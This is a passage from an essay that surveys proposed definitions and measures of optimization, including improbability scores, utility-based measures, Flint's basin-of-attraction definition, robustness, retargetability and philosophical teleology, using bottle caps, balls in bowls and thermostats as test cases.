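A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* gave a more general reason why improbability is a poor test. The score uses only the probability of a result if no optimizer is present, but a result is evidence for whichever explanation predicts it better. Suppose every optimizer were known to achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result would then be evidence against an optimizer, even though only one result in 1,024 would be that good by chance. Similarly, water staying in an upside-down bottle is nearly impossible if the bottle is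 open and nearly certain if a rigid lid closes it. The score of 10²¹ bits is therefore overwhelming evidence that something is blocking the neck, but no evidence that the thing is an optimizer.

### Measures that use the size of the improvement

The original measure uses only the order of the outcomes. Armstrong objected that it measures how hard a solution is to find but not how good it is. An AI need not be feared if its solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than a human's but only slightly better. If the measure rates trivial systems too highly because it uses only the order, adding information about how much better each outcome is might correct it.

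Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel looked for such a measure in 2023. MacDermott published *Towards Measures of Optimisation* in May, and the follow-up in August, *Optimisation Measures*, contains an impossibility result. Both posts use *utilities*, numbers that represent how strongly an agent prefers each outcome. In one August example, three outcomes are equally likely under the baseline and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an average utility of 3, while a gamble with equal chances of the worst and best outcomes averages 2. Yudkowsky's measure nevertheless ranks the gamble higher, with an average of 0.79 bits compared with 0.58 for the safe action.

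The first alternative in the May post replaces the share of probability with a share of expected utility, counted from the worst outcome upwards. If "kept" has a utility of 1 and "spilled" a utility of 0, with even odds under the baseline, all the expected utility comes from "kept", so the share is one and the cap scores 0 bits. A program that wins a game with no draws also scores 0 by the same calculation, so this measure doesn't distinguish the cap from the program.

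The score also changes if someone adds a terrible outcome that has no chance of happening. Adding "the bottle explodes", with a utility of −1,000 and a probability of zero, raises the cap's score from 0 to 0.999 bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel rejected the measure because of this sensitivity. Under their formula, such an addition moves the score up towards Yudkowsky's original one, although they wrote that it could make the score arbitrarily low.

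A second approach comes from John Wentworth, who showed that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to minimizing the length of a certain coded description. Each bit of length corresponds to one unit of utility, so valuing the litre of water at 1,000 units rather than 1 makes the cap a thousand times more powerful by this measure. Alex Altair's tentative proposal, as *Optimisation Measures* adapts it, divides the gain in average utility by the size of the baseline average. The cap raises the chance of keeping the water from 0.01 to 0.99, so it scores 98. Adding 1 to both utilities leaves the preferences unchanged but lowers the score to 0.97.

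The August post sets out six formal conditions that a good measure might satisfy:

1. Small changes in the probabilities or utilities never make the score jump.
2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
3. Adding the same number to every utility leaves the score unchanged.
4. The score is zero if average utility stays at its baseline level.
5. Higher average utility always means a higher score.
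6. The score for a lottery between two results is the average of their scores, weighted by their chances.

A seventh, informal condition is that the measure should be "interesting and not weird". It should offer some insight that expected utility does not.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel proved that the six formal conditions leave little besides expected utility. Condition 6 requires the score to be an average of separate scores for each outcome. Condition 5 requires these separate scores to rank every lottery as the utilities do. A standard theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern then implies that the separate scores are the utilities, apart from the choice of unit and zero. Condition 4 places the zero at the baseline average. The simplest remaining measure is the gain in average utility divided by the difference in utility between two chosen outcomes.

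If the chosen outcomes are success and failure, this is the difference in probability that put the cap ahead of the builder in the removal test. The unit can depend on the baseline in more complicated ways, so the paper treats the theorem as moderately strong evidence, rather than proof, that no measure meets all seven conditions. A specially chosen unit could put the builder ahead, but nothing in the six conditions favours such a unit.

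Scott Garrabrant suggested a measure that gives up condition 6. It uses KL-divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The score is the smallest KL-divergence from the baseline needed to reach an average utility at least as high as the action achieves. An action that changes the world a great deal for a small benefit therefore gets little credit. *Optimisation Measures* gives an extended version that also covers harmful actions and meets the first five conditions.

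It does worse than the original on this problem. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the probabilities from the removal test give the bowl 6.6 bits, the cap 6.5, the thermostat 4.2 and the builder only 3.3. The builder comes last because, when success was almost impossible beforehand, the formula depends almost entirely on the remaining chance of failure, and builders fail more often than caps. Swapping the two sets of probabilities in the formula would put the builder first. According to the paper, other notions of disturbance are possible, so the order of the four systems also depends on which notion is used.

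None of the seven conditions concerns which systems should count as optimizers. MacDermott later worked on that question with other colleagues. Their paper, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), defines a measure for causal models, which describe how some variables affect others.

*Order-theoretic optimization*, a Dovetail page, separates whether a system optimizes from how strongly it does so. Its definition uses an ordering of states from worse to better and an ordering of times from earlier to later, and depends on whether the system's state moves up the first ordering as time passes. This requires no probabilities, though comparing the strength of two systems typically takes a probability measure or a utility function. Like *Defining optimization*, the page counts a ball rolling down a hill as optimizing. A capped bottle, by contrast, holds the same amount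 of water at the end of the day as at the start, so its state never moves up the ordering. The state of a room that a thermostat has kept at 20 °C all day doesn't move up either.

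## Requiring a return to the target after a disturbance

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimization mainly by whether a system gets back on course after a disturbance, whereas Yudkowsky looks at how improbable the final state is. The cap on an upside-down bottle can score very high for improbability, but it does nothing to return a drop that has already spilled. Builders, however, will rebuild a wall that someone knocks down overnight.

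Under Flint's definition, an optimizing system has three features:

1. It tends towards a target set from every state in a basin of attraction.
2. The target set is smaller than the basin.
3. It keeps tending towards the same target set despite perturbations.

The system has to contain everything that brings about the outcome. To describe building a house, Flint imagines a sealed chamber that holds the builders, their food and beds, the materials, a power source and the blueprint. The whole chamber qualifies as an optimizing system because many starting arrangements of healthy builders and usable materials lead to a house that matches the blueprint. The definition is outcome-based because it refers only to the states that a system passes through.

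### A program that recovers from interference

Flint's first example of optimization is a short program that finds the square root of two. It adjusts an estimate, x, to minimize (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² is 2 and has slope 4x(x² − 2). The program repeatedly subtracts a thousandth of the slope from x until the slope is almost zero. If the first guess is 1, the slope is −4, so the first step moves x to 1.004.

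If someone overwrites the estimate with 5 while the program is running, the next step lowers it to 4.54, and later steps return it to 1.414. Most software does not recover from such a change. For example, overwriting a variable in a running web server will probably crash it or make it give a wrong answer.

Flint describes the basin as every number that the computer can store, but this code's basin is smaller. Starting estimates between 0.01 and 15 lead to 1.414. An estimate of −1 leads to −1.414, the other square root, and an estimate of 0 never changes because the slope there is zero. An estimate of 25 makes the program overshoot by more at every step. The smaller basin doesn't undermine Flint's argument, because he stresses that every basin has a boundary.

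Overwriting the estimate leaves the program intact, so it is like pushing the ball. But an observer needs to know where the program stores its estimate, so the test is harder to run on unfamiliar software than on a ball.

The definition is harder to apply to programs that don't work step by step. A commenter on the essay described a program that minimizes a function by using algebra to find where the slope is zero. Given (x − 3)², it would compute the slope, 2(x − 3), and return 3. It seems to be an optimizer, but it has no current estimate to disturb. Another commenter suggested treating the computer's whole physical state as the starting point. But then a program that adds two and two would also count as an optimizer, because it takes the computer from many possible memory states to one in which the output is 4.

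### Billiard balls and satellites

Flint gives two examples of systems that fail this requirement. Billiard balls rolling around a table will come to rest somewhere, but moving one while they roll changes where they stop. A satellite behaves more predictably, but a nudge leaves it in a slightly different orbit, and nothing brings it back to the old one.

Both verdicts depend on the choice of target. If the target is "every ball is at rest", friction stops the balls after any opening shot, and moving a ball only delays this. Flint writes that the table is not robust along any dimension, but with this target it is robust to changes in the balls' speeds.

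A reader of the essay made a similar point about the satellite. Air resistance gradually drags down a satellite in low orbit, so it does tend towards the state of being wreckage on the ground. If it has thrusters that hold its orbit, it also tends towards that orbit, and air resistance becomes one of the perturbations it overcomes.

### The ball with and without friction

Near the bottom of a smooth bowl, a simple equation describes the ball's motion along a line through the centre:

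m x″ = −k x − c x′

Here x is the ball's distance from the centre, x′ is its velocity, x″ is its acceleration and m is its mass. The term −k x is the pull back towards the centre, which grows with distance. The term −c x′ is friction, which opposes the motion.

The ball's energy is E = ½ m x′² + ½ k x², the sum of its energy of motion and its energy of height. Its rate of change is x′(m x″ + k x), and substituting the equation of motion gives

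dE/dt = −c x′²

The right-hand side is never positive, so the ball never gains energy. It is zero only when the ball is still. If the ball stops partway up the wall, the slope sets it moving again and it loses more energy. This continues until the ball rests at the centre.

If a 100-gram ball with k = 2.5 newtons per metre and c = 0.05 kilograms per second is released 5 cm from the centre, its swings take about 16 seconds to shrink below 1 mm. If someone then moves the ball back out to 5 cm, this takes another 16 seconds. The ball has a basin, a smaller target set and a tendency to return, so it qualifies as an optimizing system.

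Without friction, c is zero and the energy never changes. The ball swings 5 cm to either side forever, and if someone moves it out to 6 cm, it swings 6 cm to either side forever. It fails the requirement for the same reason as the satellite. Polishing the bowl raised the ball's optimization power, but it makes the ball a worse optimizing system because the ball takes longer to settle.

The thermostat also qualifies if the system includes the room, the heater and the fuel. After someone opens a window and closes it, the room returns to 20 °C. But the room also qualifies with the heating switched off. If it is a steady 5 °C outside, the room drifts towards 5 °C from any starting temperature, and does so again after someone warms it with a hairdryer. Under this definition, the thermostat changes the room's target, but the room qualifies whether or not anything is measuring the temperature.

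### The attractor objection

In mathematics, an *attractor* is a set of states that a system settles into from many starting points. Flint acknowledges that his target sets are very close to attractors. In a review of his essay for LessWrong's *2020 Review*, Vanessa Kosoy argued that his definition is just the definition of an attractor and is not especially novel, so its value has to come from its applications.

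Kosoy also argued that the third part of the definition is redundant. Suppose a push moves the ball to a new spot on the wall. If that spot is in the basin, the first part already implies that the ball will move toward the target from there. If it is outside the basin, the definition does not require the ball to return.

The argument works for a single push that changes only the variables in the description, which are the ball's position and velocity. It doesn't cover flicking the ball every five seconds, so that it stays in the basin but never settles. It also doesn't cover putting a fence across the bowl, because the description doesn't include fences.

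The third part of the definition also rules out the billiards example. Suppose the target set is one particular final arrangement of the balls, and the basin is every state that leads to it. The basin is larger than the target set, so the table meets the first two parts of the definition. But the basin is so thin that almost any nudge to a rolling ball will lead to a different arrangement, so the table fails if it must recover from nudges of a certain size. The standard definition of an attractor has a similar effect, since it requires a wide variety of starting conditions and stability under slight disturbances. Kosoy's main point therefore holds even if the third part is not strictly redundant.

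Defining optimizing systems as attractors makes them very common. In the comments on his essay, Flint accepted that a galaxy collapsing into a black hole would qualify, and compared it to a ball rolling down a hill. Kosoy objected that a theory of "optimization risks" built on this definition would have to cover pandemics and runaway global warming as well as AI. She thought the definition left out learning, which lets an agent bring about an outcome in many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in.

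Flint's definition fails for anyone who wants to exclude the ball in a bowl. The main reason to consider it an improvement on earlier definitions is that it excludes the bottle cap.

### Why the cap fails

Flint takes the system to be the bottle, the cap and the water, and the configuration space to be every arrangement of the water molecules, inside or outside the bottle. The basin and the target set are both the set of arrangements in which all the water is inside.

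Flint gives two reasons why water in a bottle is not an optimizing system. First, the target set is no smaller than the basin, so the water stays among the states where it began rather than moving into a narrower set. Flint compares it to a rock on a beach, whose molecules stay bound together without tending towards anything. Second, if someone moves a single molecule out of the bottle, it doesn't tend to go back in. Flint regards this as the first reason in another form, because if escaped water did return, the basin would include states with water outside the bottle, making it larger than the target set.

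A reader objected that Flint had chosen to make the basin equal to the target set. Flint could instead have proposed a basin containing every arrangement of the water in a sealed room, and then asked whether the water tends to end up in the bottle. With an ordinary cap it doesn't. The reader also imagined a cap that lets molecules in but not out, which would gradually collect all the water in the room.

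This variation supports Flint. The ordinary cap still fails with the larger basin, so he did not have to stipulate that it does. The one-way cap passes because it does something that neither an ordinary cap nor any other passive cap at the same temperature as the room could do. Such a cap would have to compress the vapour without using any energy, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids.

### The same bottle with a different target

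The exclusion is less secure for a target that Flint does not consider, such as "the water is at the bottom of the capped bottle". If the bottle is half full and standing upright, the basin is every arrangement of the water inside it, including water splashed up the walls and into the neck. The target set contains only the arrangements in which the water has settled.

This target set is much smaller than the basin. If we divide the inside of the bottle into 1,000 cells of one millilitre, there are about 10²⁹⁹ ways to fill 500 of them with water, and only one way to fill the lowest 500. The water also returns to the target set after a disturbance. If someone shakes the bottle, the water sloshes until internal friction uses up the energy, and then it settles. If someone turns the bottle upside down, the water runs to the cap, and it runs back when they set the bottle upright. Without the cap,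 turning the bottle upside down would empty it.

The capped bottle therefore meets all three parts of the definition. Neither of Flint's reasons applies, even though only the target has changed.

Flint's reply to another commenter suggests that he would accept this. The commenter described a bottle cap holding a little water. The water evaporates, so the cap tends to end up empty, and in a sealed container the vapour might condense into a puddle somewhere else. Flint answered that his example was about a cap on a bottle, but he agreed that a container designed to evaporate water poured anywhere into it and condense it in a central area would be an optimizing system, even though it has nothing resembling agency. The half-full bottle does much the same thing more simply, because the water runs downhill.

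He could also correctly point out that gravity returns the water to the bottom, while the cap only keeps it from escaping. But his definition applies to whole systems, and he rejects the question of which part does the optimizing. The cap can also meet the definition without any water. Another commenter noted that it "optimizes" for keeping its own shape, because it springs back when bent slightly.

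The best defence of Flint's definition is that it should apply to a system and a target together. The capped bottle then optimizes for keeping water low but not for keeping water in. This gives the right answer to the original example for a good reason, which neither the removal test nor a minimum score in bits could do. But the question "Is this an optimizing system?" then becomes "Is there any target for which this is an optimizing system?", and the answer is nearly always yes. The definition solves the cap case for one target, but the difficulty is now in choosing the targets and variables.

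Under this definition, one system can therefore have many targets, as the liver can under the removal test. The commenter who raised the cap's shape worried that a program might count as optimizing something incidental, such as the average size of the numbers in its neural network.

### How much smaller the target set has to be

One way to try to exclude trivial targets is to require the target set to be *much* smaller than the basin. *The ground of optimization* calls for a target set that is small relative to the basin, but does not give a figure. If one state fewer is enough, the requirement excludes very little. In the discussion, Flint suggested measuring the degree of optimization by comparing the sizes of the two sets. By that measure, the half-full bottle has a much higher degree of optimization than the ball. Swings of under 1 mm make up one part in 2,500 of the states with swings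 of under 5 cm, because distance and speed are both 50 times smaller.

The ratio, like a score in bits, depends on details that seem irrelevant. One commenter considered a program that only sets a variable to zero. The target is one state in 256 if the variable has 8 binary digits and one in 18 billion billion if it has 64, although the program is no more impressive. The commenter suggested choosing the configuration space with the simplest description, but thought the result would still depend on the observer's assumptions.

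Under the second law of thermodynamics, the universe tends towards states of maximum entropy, in which matter and energy are spread out evenly. Entropy measures how many arrangements of particles fit a given overall description, and almost all possible arrangements fit the evenly spread one. The target set is therefore nearly as large as the basin, so Flint concludes that the universe is not an optimizing system, or is at best an extremely weak one. One reader replied that a system which gets nearly everything into its target set should count as a strong optimizer. But a system could then count as a strong optimizer because its target is large, which would make it easier for an ordinary bottle cap to qualify.

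A commenter's example of a metal bar is harder to answer. If one end of the bar is hot, heat spreads until the temperature is the same throughout. Suppose we divide the bar into ten segments and record each one's temperature as one of 100 values. Only 100 of the 10²⁰ possible records show a uniform temperature, so the target set is tiny and the bar qualifies easily. But if we instead describe the motion of every atom, nearly all the arrangements with the same total energy have a practically uniform temperature. The target set is then no longer small, and the bar fails to qualify, as the universe does.

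Friction also turns the ball's energy into heat as it settles. A ball released 5 cm from the centre loses about three thousandths of a joule, which at room temperature adds about 10¹⁸ bits of entropy to the surroundings. Shrinking the swings from 5 cm to 1 mm removes only about 11 bits from the description of the ball. If the configuration space includes every particle, the ball doesn't move into a smaller set of states.

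Another commenter argued that this applies to every closed physical system, such as a sealed box containing soil, air and fungal spores. A mushroom grows, but it gives off heat, so the contents have more possible states at the end than at the start. Builders give off heat too. *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025) treats this as a general constraint. An agent can reduce the entropy of one part of the world only if total entropy does not fall, for example by dumping waste heat into the environment.

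Flint considers the related worry that, strictly speaking, there are no optimizing systems, because any closed system eventually runs out of power and decays into a uniform gas. He doesn't think this is very serious, because people don't usually mention the heat death of the universe when they describe a thermostat. He suggests either assuming an outside power supply or setting a time limit. *Defining optimization* similarly suggests that optimization may be temporary in systems whose states eventually spread out over the whole state space.

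A time limit doesn't answer the objection about heat, because friction starts producing heat on the ball's first swing. An outside power supply doesn't answer it either unless heat can also leave the system. If it can, the mushroom, the house and the resting ball all end in a smaller set of states than they started in, even in a description that covers every particle. But the same is true of the water in a shaken bottle, which warms very slightly as it settles, loses the heat to the room and ends up at the bottom.

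## Ranking systems by the range of disturbances they overcome

A ball in a bowl recovers from a push. Builders can do that and also cope with late deliveries, a week of rain and a broken cement mixer. Perhaps being an optimizer is a matter of degree, with the ball near the bottom of the scale and the builders far above it.

### The helpful robot and the superintelligent cap

Flint illustrates the scale with a ball in a valley. The ball still reaches the bottom after a push, but a barrier across the slope would stop it, as would turning the ball into a cube. *The ground of optimization* then adds an intelligent robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The target set and the basin stay the same, but the robot lifts the ball over the barrier. Flint sees a continuous gradient of systems between the unaided ball and the ball with the robot. He excludes the billiard table altogether,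 so the scale still has a zero.

Armstrong had proposed something similar in 2018, in a comment on Filan's post. He imagined a superintelligent bottle cap that was dedicated to staying on its bottle and had manufacturing arms. No human could expect to get it off. An ordinary cap also stays on, but Armstrong did not count it as a genuine optimizer, because an optimizer does its job in many more environments, including some where an opponent is working against it.

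His essay *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* compares how well a thermostat, a person and a superintelligent robot keep track of the temperature as conditions get harder. In a laboratory, all three succeed. In everyday life, someone might leave the thermostat's thermometer in the sun, making its reading too high, whereas a person or a robot would move the thermometer into the shade. If a rather dumb opponent tampers with the equipment, the thermostat fails but the person usually copes. A very clever opponent fools the person but not the robot. Even the robot fails in some possible environments. The essay is about whether something inside each system represents temperature, but a similar ranking would apply to keeping a room warm.

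The superintelligent cap stays on in every circumstance where the ordinary cap would, and in others as well. It therefore ranks higher no matter how one counts the circumstances, and the comparison involves no arbitrary threshold. Most pairs of systems are harder to compare, including the ball with and without the robot.

### One flipped bit

Flint points out that the robot adds new weaknesses. Flipping a single bit in a critical memory cell can disable a computer, while hardly any microscopic change to a valley will stop a ball from reaching the bottom. In his example, disabling the robot may do little harm, because the ball can still roll down unaided. Changing the robot's goal is worse, because if the flipped bit reverses a sign in its calculations, the robot may carry the ball to the highest point. The unaided ball would have reached the bottom. Each system therefore succeeds in some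 cases where the other fails, so ranking them requires a way of counting those cases.

Flint mentions the number of dimensions along which a system tolerates change and the size of the changes it tolerates. He gives no rule for combining them, and ranking by either one can place a plain bowl above a bowl with a robot.

Suppose we rank systems by the number of dimensions in which they tolerate disturbances. The ball has four if the description records its position and velocity across the bowl. If the robot's memory holds eight billion bits and 1% of them are critical, the robot tolerates changes to the other 7.92 billion and ranks far higher. But gluing an unused memory stick of the same size under the bowl would add eight billion harmless dimensions, and the bowl would rank higher again. If we instead use the share of dimensions in which each system tolerates disturbances, the bowl scores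 100% and the robot about 99%.

Comparing the sizes of disturbances requires a common unit, such as energy. Knocking a 100-gram ball out of a bowl 5 cm deep takes about a twentieth of a joule. Flipping a bit in the robot's memory chip takes very roughly a hundred-trillionth of a joule. If we rank systems by the smallest disturbance that defeats them, the bowl is trillions of times more robust than the robot. But the robot ranks higher if we use the largest disturbance each system survives, because it can fetch a ball thrown across the room. Ranking by size also favors brute strength. A welded steel lid withstands more than a plastic cap, although it is no more of an optimizer.

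A third method gives each disturbance a probability and ranks systems by their overall chance of success. Suppose something blocks the ball's path on one day in 1,000, and a fault makes the robot hold the ball back on one day in 100. The plain bowl then succeeds on 99.9% of days and the bowl with the robot on about 99%. If something blocks the path on one day in ten, the plain bowl drops to 90% and ranks below the bowl with the robot. This ranking at least depends on facts about the surroundings, but it favours sturdy objects under ordinary conditions. A concrete block can keep cars out of a lane for decades, through heatwaves, strikes and power cuts, which few human guards could do.

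One fix is to count only disturbances to a system's surroundings and ignore changes to its parts. Flipping a bit in the robot would no longer count, so the ball with the robot would again succeed wherever the unaided ball does. But this requires separating the optimizer from its surroundings, which Flint thinks can be done for a robot moving a vase but not for a tree. The fix also still ranks the concrete block above the guard, because the block's advantage comes from ordinary events in its surroundings.

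### Changing the target with a small adjustment

Flint's other measure, retargetability, is whether a microscopic change to a system would leave it an equally robust optimizing system that tends towards a different target set. Altering a few memory registers can make a robot take a vase to a different place. A tree is harder to redirect, because giving it leaves of another shape would mean editing the DNA in all its cells at once. Flint thinks there is generally no microscopic change that would redirect a ball in a valley. He suggests that retargetability may point to something like the concept of an agent.

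The thermostat does very well because it has a dial. Some digital thermostats can even meet the requirement that the change be microscopic. In binary, 20 is 10100 and 22 is 10110, so changing one stored bit can raise the setting from 20 °C to 22 °C.

The bottle cap has no such setting. Drilling a small hole in it lets water escape without giving the cap a new target. Someone could move the cap to another bottle, but that means moving the whole cap.

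The ball in a bowl is a less clear case than the ball in a valley, because a bowl is easy to tilt. With a 100-gram ball and k = 2.5 newtons per metre, the bowl from the equation of motion curves like part of a sphere of radius R = mg/k, or about 39 cm, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Tilting the bowl by an angle θ, in radians, moves the resting point Rθ along the wall, so one degree of tilt moves it about 7 mm. After a push, the ball returns to the new resting point.

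If the rim is 10 cm from the centre, tilts of up to about 15° in any direction can put the resting point almost anywhere in the bowl. Treating each patch 1 mm in radius as a target gives about 10,000 possible targets, compared with 26 for a thermostat dial that runs from 5 °C to 30 °C in one-degree steps.

Requiring the system to stay equally robust rules out most of these targets. In the level bowl, the ball rests 13 mm below the rim. With 10° of tilt, it rests only about 1.4 mm below the lowest part of the rim, so a light tap can send it out. But with 1° of tilt the depth is still 11 mm, so tilting the bowl slightly gives the ball a range of new targets with little loss of robustness.

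Retargetability excludes the bottle cap, but it can't reliably separate the thermostat from the ball in a bowl. Tilting the bowl moves every atom in it, whereas turning a dial moves one small part, but this difference disappears if the bowl sits on a stand with a levelling screw. Turning the screw shifts the ball's target, just as turning the dial shifts the room's target temperature.

Requiring optimizers to be easy to retarget would also exclude some dangerous ones. Armstrong's superintelligent cap might keep many copies of its goal and repair any that changed. It would clearly be an optimizer, but it would be very hard to retarget because someone would have to alter all the copies at once, as with the tree's DNA.

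### Succeeding without knowing which world it is in

Kosoy's requirement that an agent learn which world it is in, and succeed in many of them, concerns a different kind of breadth. According to her review of Flint's essay, this idea underlies the theory of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. It is also implicit in the definition of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which can be written as

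Intelligence of an agent = Σ 2^(−K) × V

The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate, counting the rewards as part of the environment. V is the agent's expected total reward in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates that environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. The lengths depend on which computer runs the programs. *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, which uses a similar measure of length, cites an argument that the choice of computer makes little difference for any realistic pair.

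Pushing the ball changes the state of one world, while moving a system to another world can change what its actions do. Suppose two houses each have two unlabelled switches, one for a heater and one for an air conditioner, with their positions swapped in the second house. A thermostat that always operates the left-hand switch keeps the first house warm but makes the second colder and colder. A person would succeed in both houses by trying a switch and, if the room cooled, trying the other one.

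The bottle cap does surprisingly well across environments. It keeps water in a bottle that is upright, upside down or in orbit, without detecting which, because staying in place works in all three. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, a 2024 essay by Alex Altair, who leads Dovetail, gives the similar case of a program that always follows the left-hand wall. The program will get to the end of any maze without loops, but we learn nothing interesting about agency from its success. Altair therefore wants the class of environments to be diverse.

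Dovetail's page *Agent* explains why diversity of environments matters. Actions that help in one environment may do harm in another, so a system that succeeds in both must use information about its surroundings to work out which one it is in. To do that, it must contain some kind of model of the environment. This is a reason to disregard the cap's success, since the same behaviour works in all of its environments.

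| System | Conditions it handles | Conditions that defeat it | What it does differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | The bottle is upright, upside down or in orbit | Someone unscrews the cap | Nothing |
| Ball in a bowl | The ball starts anywhere on the wall | Someone turns the bowl over | Rolls in a different direction |
| Thermostat | The weather is mild or cold | The switches are the other way round | Runs the heater for more or less time |
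| Builder | The site, tools and weather are unfamiliar | There are no materials | Changes tools, methods and plans |

The ball is harder to exclude. Rolling left helps if the ball starts on the right of the bowl and does harm if it starts on the left, and the ball always rolls the correct way. If each starting point counts as an environment, the ball succeeds across environments that require different behaviour. Requiring a system to learn what its actions do in each environment, as with the two houses, would exclude both the ball and the thermostat. But it would also exclude Deep Blue, a clear optimizer, which copes with opponents it has never met but could not cope with new rules for moving the pieces. If the range of environments is narrow enough for Deep Blue to qualify, the ball may qualify too.

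Another problem Altair raises is that a giant look-up table could perform as well as an agent by listing the right action for every possible sequence of observations. With two possible observations at each step, the table would need more than a billion rows to cover 30 steps. Altair suggests excluding such tables by limiting the length of a system's description, which requires knowing about the system's inner workings. He also suggests enlarging the class of environments until a situation arises that the table has no row for, which an observer could do using outcomes alone.

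Altair's project was to find out when agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like structure. He hoped for a theorem that would give the minimum agent structure a machine-learning model must contain, given its size, running time and performance. Researchers could then infer something about a network's internals from what it achieves. In 2024, Altair wrote that his group did not even have a precise conjecture yet, and that a disproof would be just as exciting as a proof.

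### The case for accepting the ball

None of these rankings has a natural cut-off between the ball and the builder. That is a reason to stop looking for one and accept, as *Defining optimization* does, that the ball is a weak optimizer. *Defining optimization* suggests that such systems seem like poor examples because people are interested in optimization that is unusual, surprising or impressive. A system can still be an optimizer without being any of these. Altair, who wrote these pages, notes in *About this wiki* that their statements about optimization are Dovetail's opinion, since researchers in the field agree on very little.

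Counting the ball as an optimizer could also help with finding agents. *Defining agents*, another Dovetail page, argues that successful agents are optimizers, so detecting optimization is a way to start detecting agents. A test for this purpose can count some balls and thermostats as optimizers as long as it doesn't miss any agents.

The biologist Daniel McShea and his collaborator Gunnar Babcock reached a similar position while studying goal-directedness, which philosophers call teleology. In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (2024), they reject the view that living things have goals and non-living things only appear to. Their *field theory* explains two features of goal-directed behaviour. *Persistence* is the ability to return to a course after a disturbance, and *plasticity* is the ability to find the course from different starting points. A thrown ball lacks persistence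 because it doesn't return to its original path after a gust of wind.

According to the theory, a goal-directed thing gets its guidance from a larger field around it. A homing torpedo, for example, moves through the sound spreading from a ship. Wherever the torpedo drifts, the sound is still there to guide it back. A bacterium follows a gradient of food molecules, and a dung beetle uses the Milky Way to roll its dung ball in a straight line.

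Babcock (2023), in *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, applies the theory to the ball in the bowl, with gravity as the field. He concludes that the ball is goal-directed, but "just barely". A falling rock ranks lower because it goes almost straight down and has little chance to leave its course and return. The torpedo ranks higher. The bottle cap would presumably rank at zero for keeping water in, because it does not return spilled water to the bottle.

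Babcock, following McShea, argues that people deny the ball a goal because they no longer find its motion mysterious. The philosopher Ernest Nagel worried that the concept of goal-directedness would become superfluous if it applied too widely, but he accepted that a pendulum might well have counted as goal-directed before Newton. Babcock imagines that scientists discover a law that predicts a bacterium's search for food almost perfectly. The bacterium would behave exactly as before, so the discovery would not show that its behaviour had never been goal-directed. By the same reasoning, Newton's laws don't show that the ball has no goal.

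A commenter on Filan's post drew the opposite conclusion from a similar comparison. The commenter compared bubbles in boiling water, which travel towards lower pressure, grow, split and disappear, to bacteria, which follow sugar, grow, divide and die. The commenter thought that bubbles don't seem like agents because people understand them, and that optimizers exist only in the minds of observers. Filan replied that he could understand a certain decision-making algorithm down to the physical level and would still regard it as an optimization algorithm. His reply supports Babcock's claim that a system can have a goal even if its behaviour can be explained. But it doesn't show that the ball has a goal, because the ball might lack one for some other reason.

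Field theory's scale is also open to dispute. Babcock ranks systems by how well they can leave a course and return to it. By that measure, a polished bowl seems to rank above a rough one, because the ball swings further and for longer before it settles. For the same reason, polishing made the ball a worse optimizing system under Flint's definition. The theory also relies on facts about where a system's guidance comes from. Babcock calls persistence and plasticity the hallmarks of goal-directedness, not its definition, so he does not offer a purely outcome-based test.

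### Pandemics and runaway warming

Counting the ball as an optimizer raises again Kosoy's objection that such a broad concept groups AI with pandemics, runaway global warming and vacuum collapse. In vacuum collapse, which is hypothetical, a bubble of lower-energy space would expand and destroy everything in its path. She thinks this grouping hides what is distinctive about AI, because these dangers need very different solutions.

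Ranking systems by breadth doesn't solve the problem, because a pandemic would rank high. A pathogen can spread through cities and villages, in hot and cold climates and despite quarantines, a wider range of conditions than most robots can handle. A reader commenting on John Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* considered a pathogen as a possible example of robust steering without an agent, since it might steer a whole population towards coughing. The reader did not think this refuted the link between steering and agency, because one could say that an agent must have built the pathogen. That answer doesn't apply to natural diseases. An evolving virus also partly meets Kosoy's requirement, because later strains adapt to immunity that earlier ones never encountered.

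Dovetail answers that agents form a narrower class within optimization. In its model, an agent has a boundary, channels for input and output, a model of the world, a representation of its values, and a mechanism, such as planning, for choosing actions. A warming climate, the ball and the cap lack most of these, and a simple thermostat has at most crude versions of some. This structural definition separates AI agents from warming, but the outcome-based part of Dovetail's account still includes the ball.

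Flint also treats agents as a subset of optimizing systems. He gives a face-recognition network as an AI system that isn't an optimizing system, a tree as an optimizing system that isn't an agent, and a robot with a goal as an agent. Kosoy objects that a tree is not an AI. She asks for an example of an AI system that optimizes without being an agent, and doubts that any exist.

If she is right, the wide concept could be more useful than her objection suggests. A researcher who tests only AI systems doesn't need to exclude balls or pandemics, and every system that passed the test for optimization would be an agent. This would not hold for software in general, because Flint's square-root program recovers from interference with its estimate but has no model of the world.

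## Requiring independent or complex causes

AI researchers began discussing the bottle cap in 2018, but philosophers had been trying to exclude pendulums and marbles in bowls from definitions of goal pursuit since the mid-twentieth century. Homing missiles and thermostats seemed to be purely physical systems that could pursue goals, and philosophers wanted to define what such machines had in common with animals and people. Their definition also covered the marble, so they added a condition about the causes that bring a system back to its goal.

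### Plasticity and persistence

Field theory took plasticity and persistence from this older debate. In 1953, the British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite identified goal-directed behaviour by its plasticity, which includes reaching a goal by different routes as well as from different starting points. In 1961, Ernest Nagel also required persistence, meaning correction after a disturbance.

Nagel put this more formally. Suppose a system has several parts and is in its goal state. A *primary variation* is a change in one part that would take the system out of the goal state if the other parts stayed as they were. The system is goal-directed if the other parts then change to keep it in the goal state or bring it back. Nagel's main example is the system that keeps a mammal's blood at about 90% water. If the animal drinks a lot, the kidneys take more water out of the blood and the muscles release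 less into it.

A marble in a bowl has both marks. Bedau calls the difficulty of excluding such systems the *equilibrium problem*. A definition can't simply exclude every system that maintains an equilibrium, because that would also exclude the blood system.

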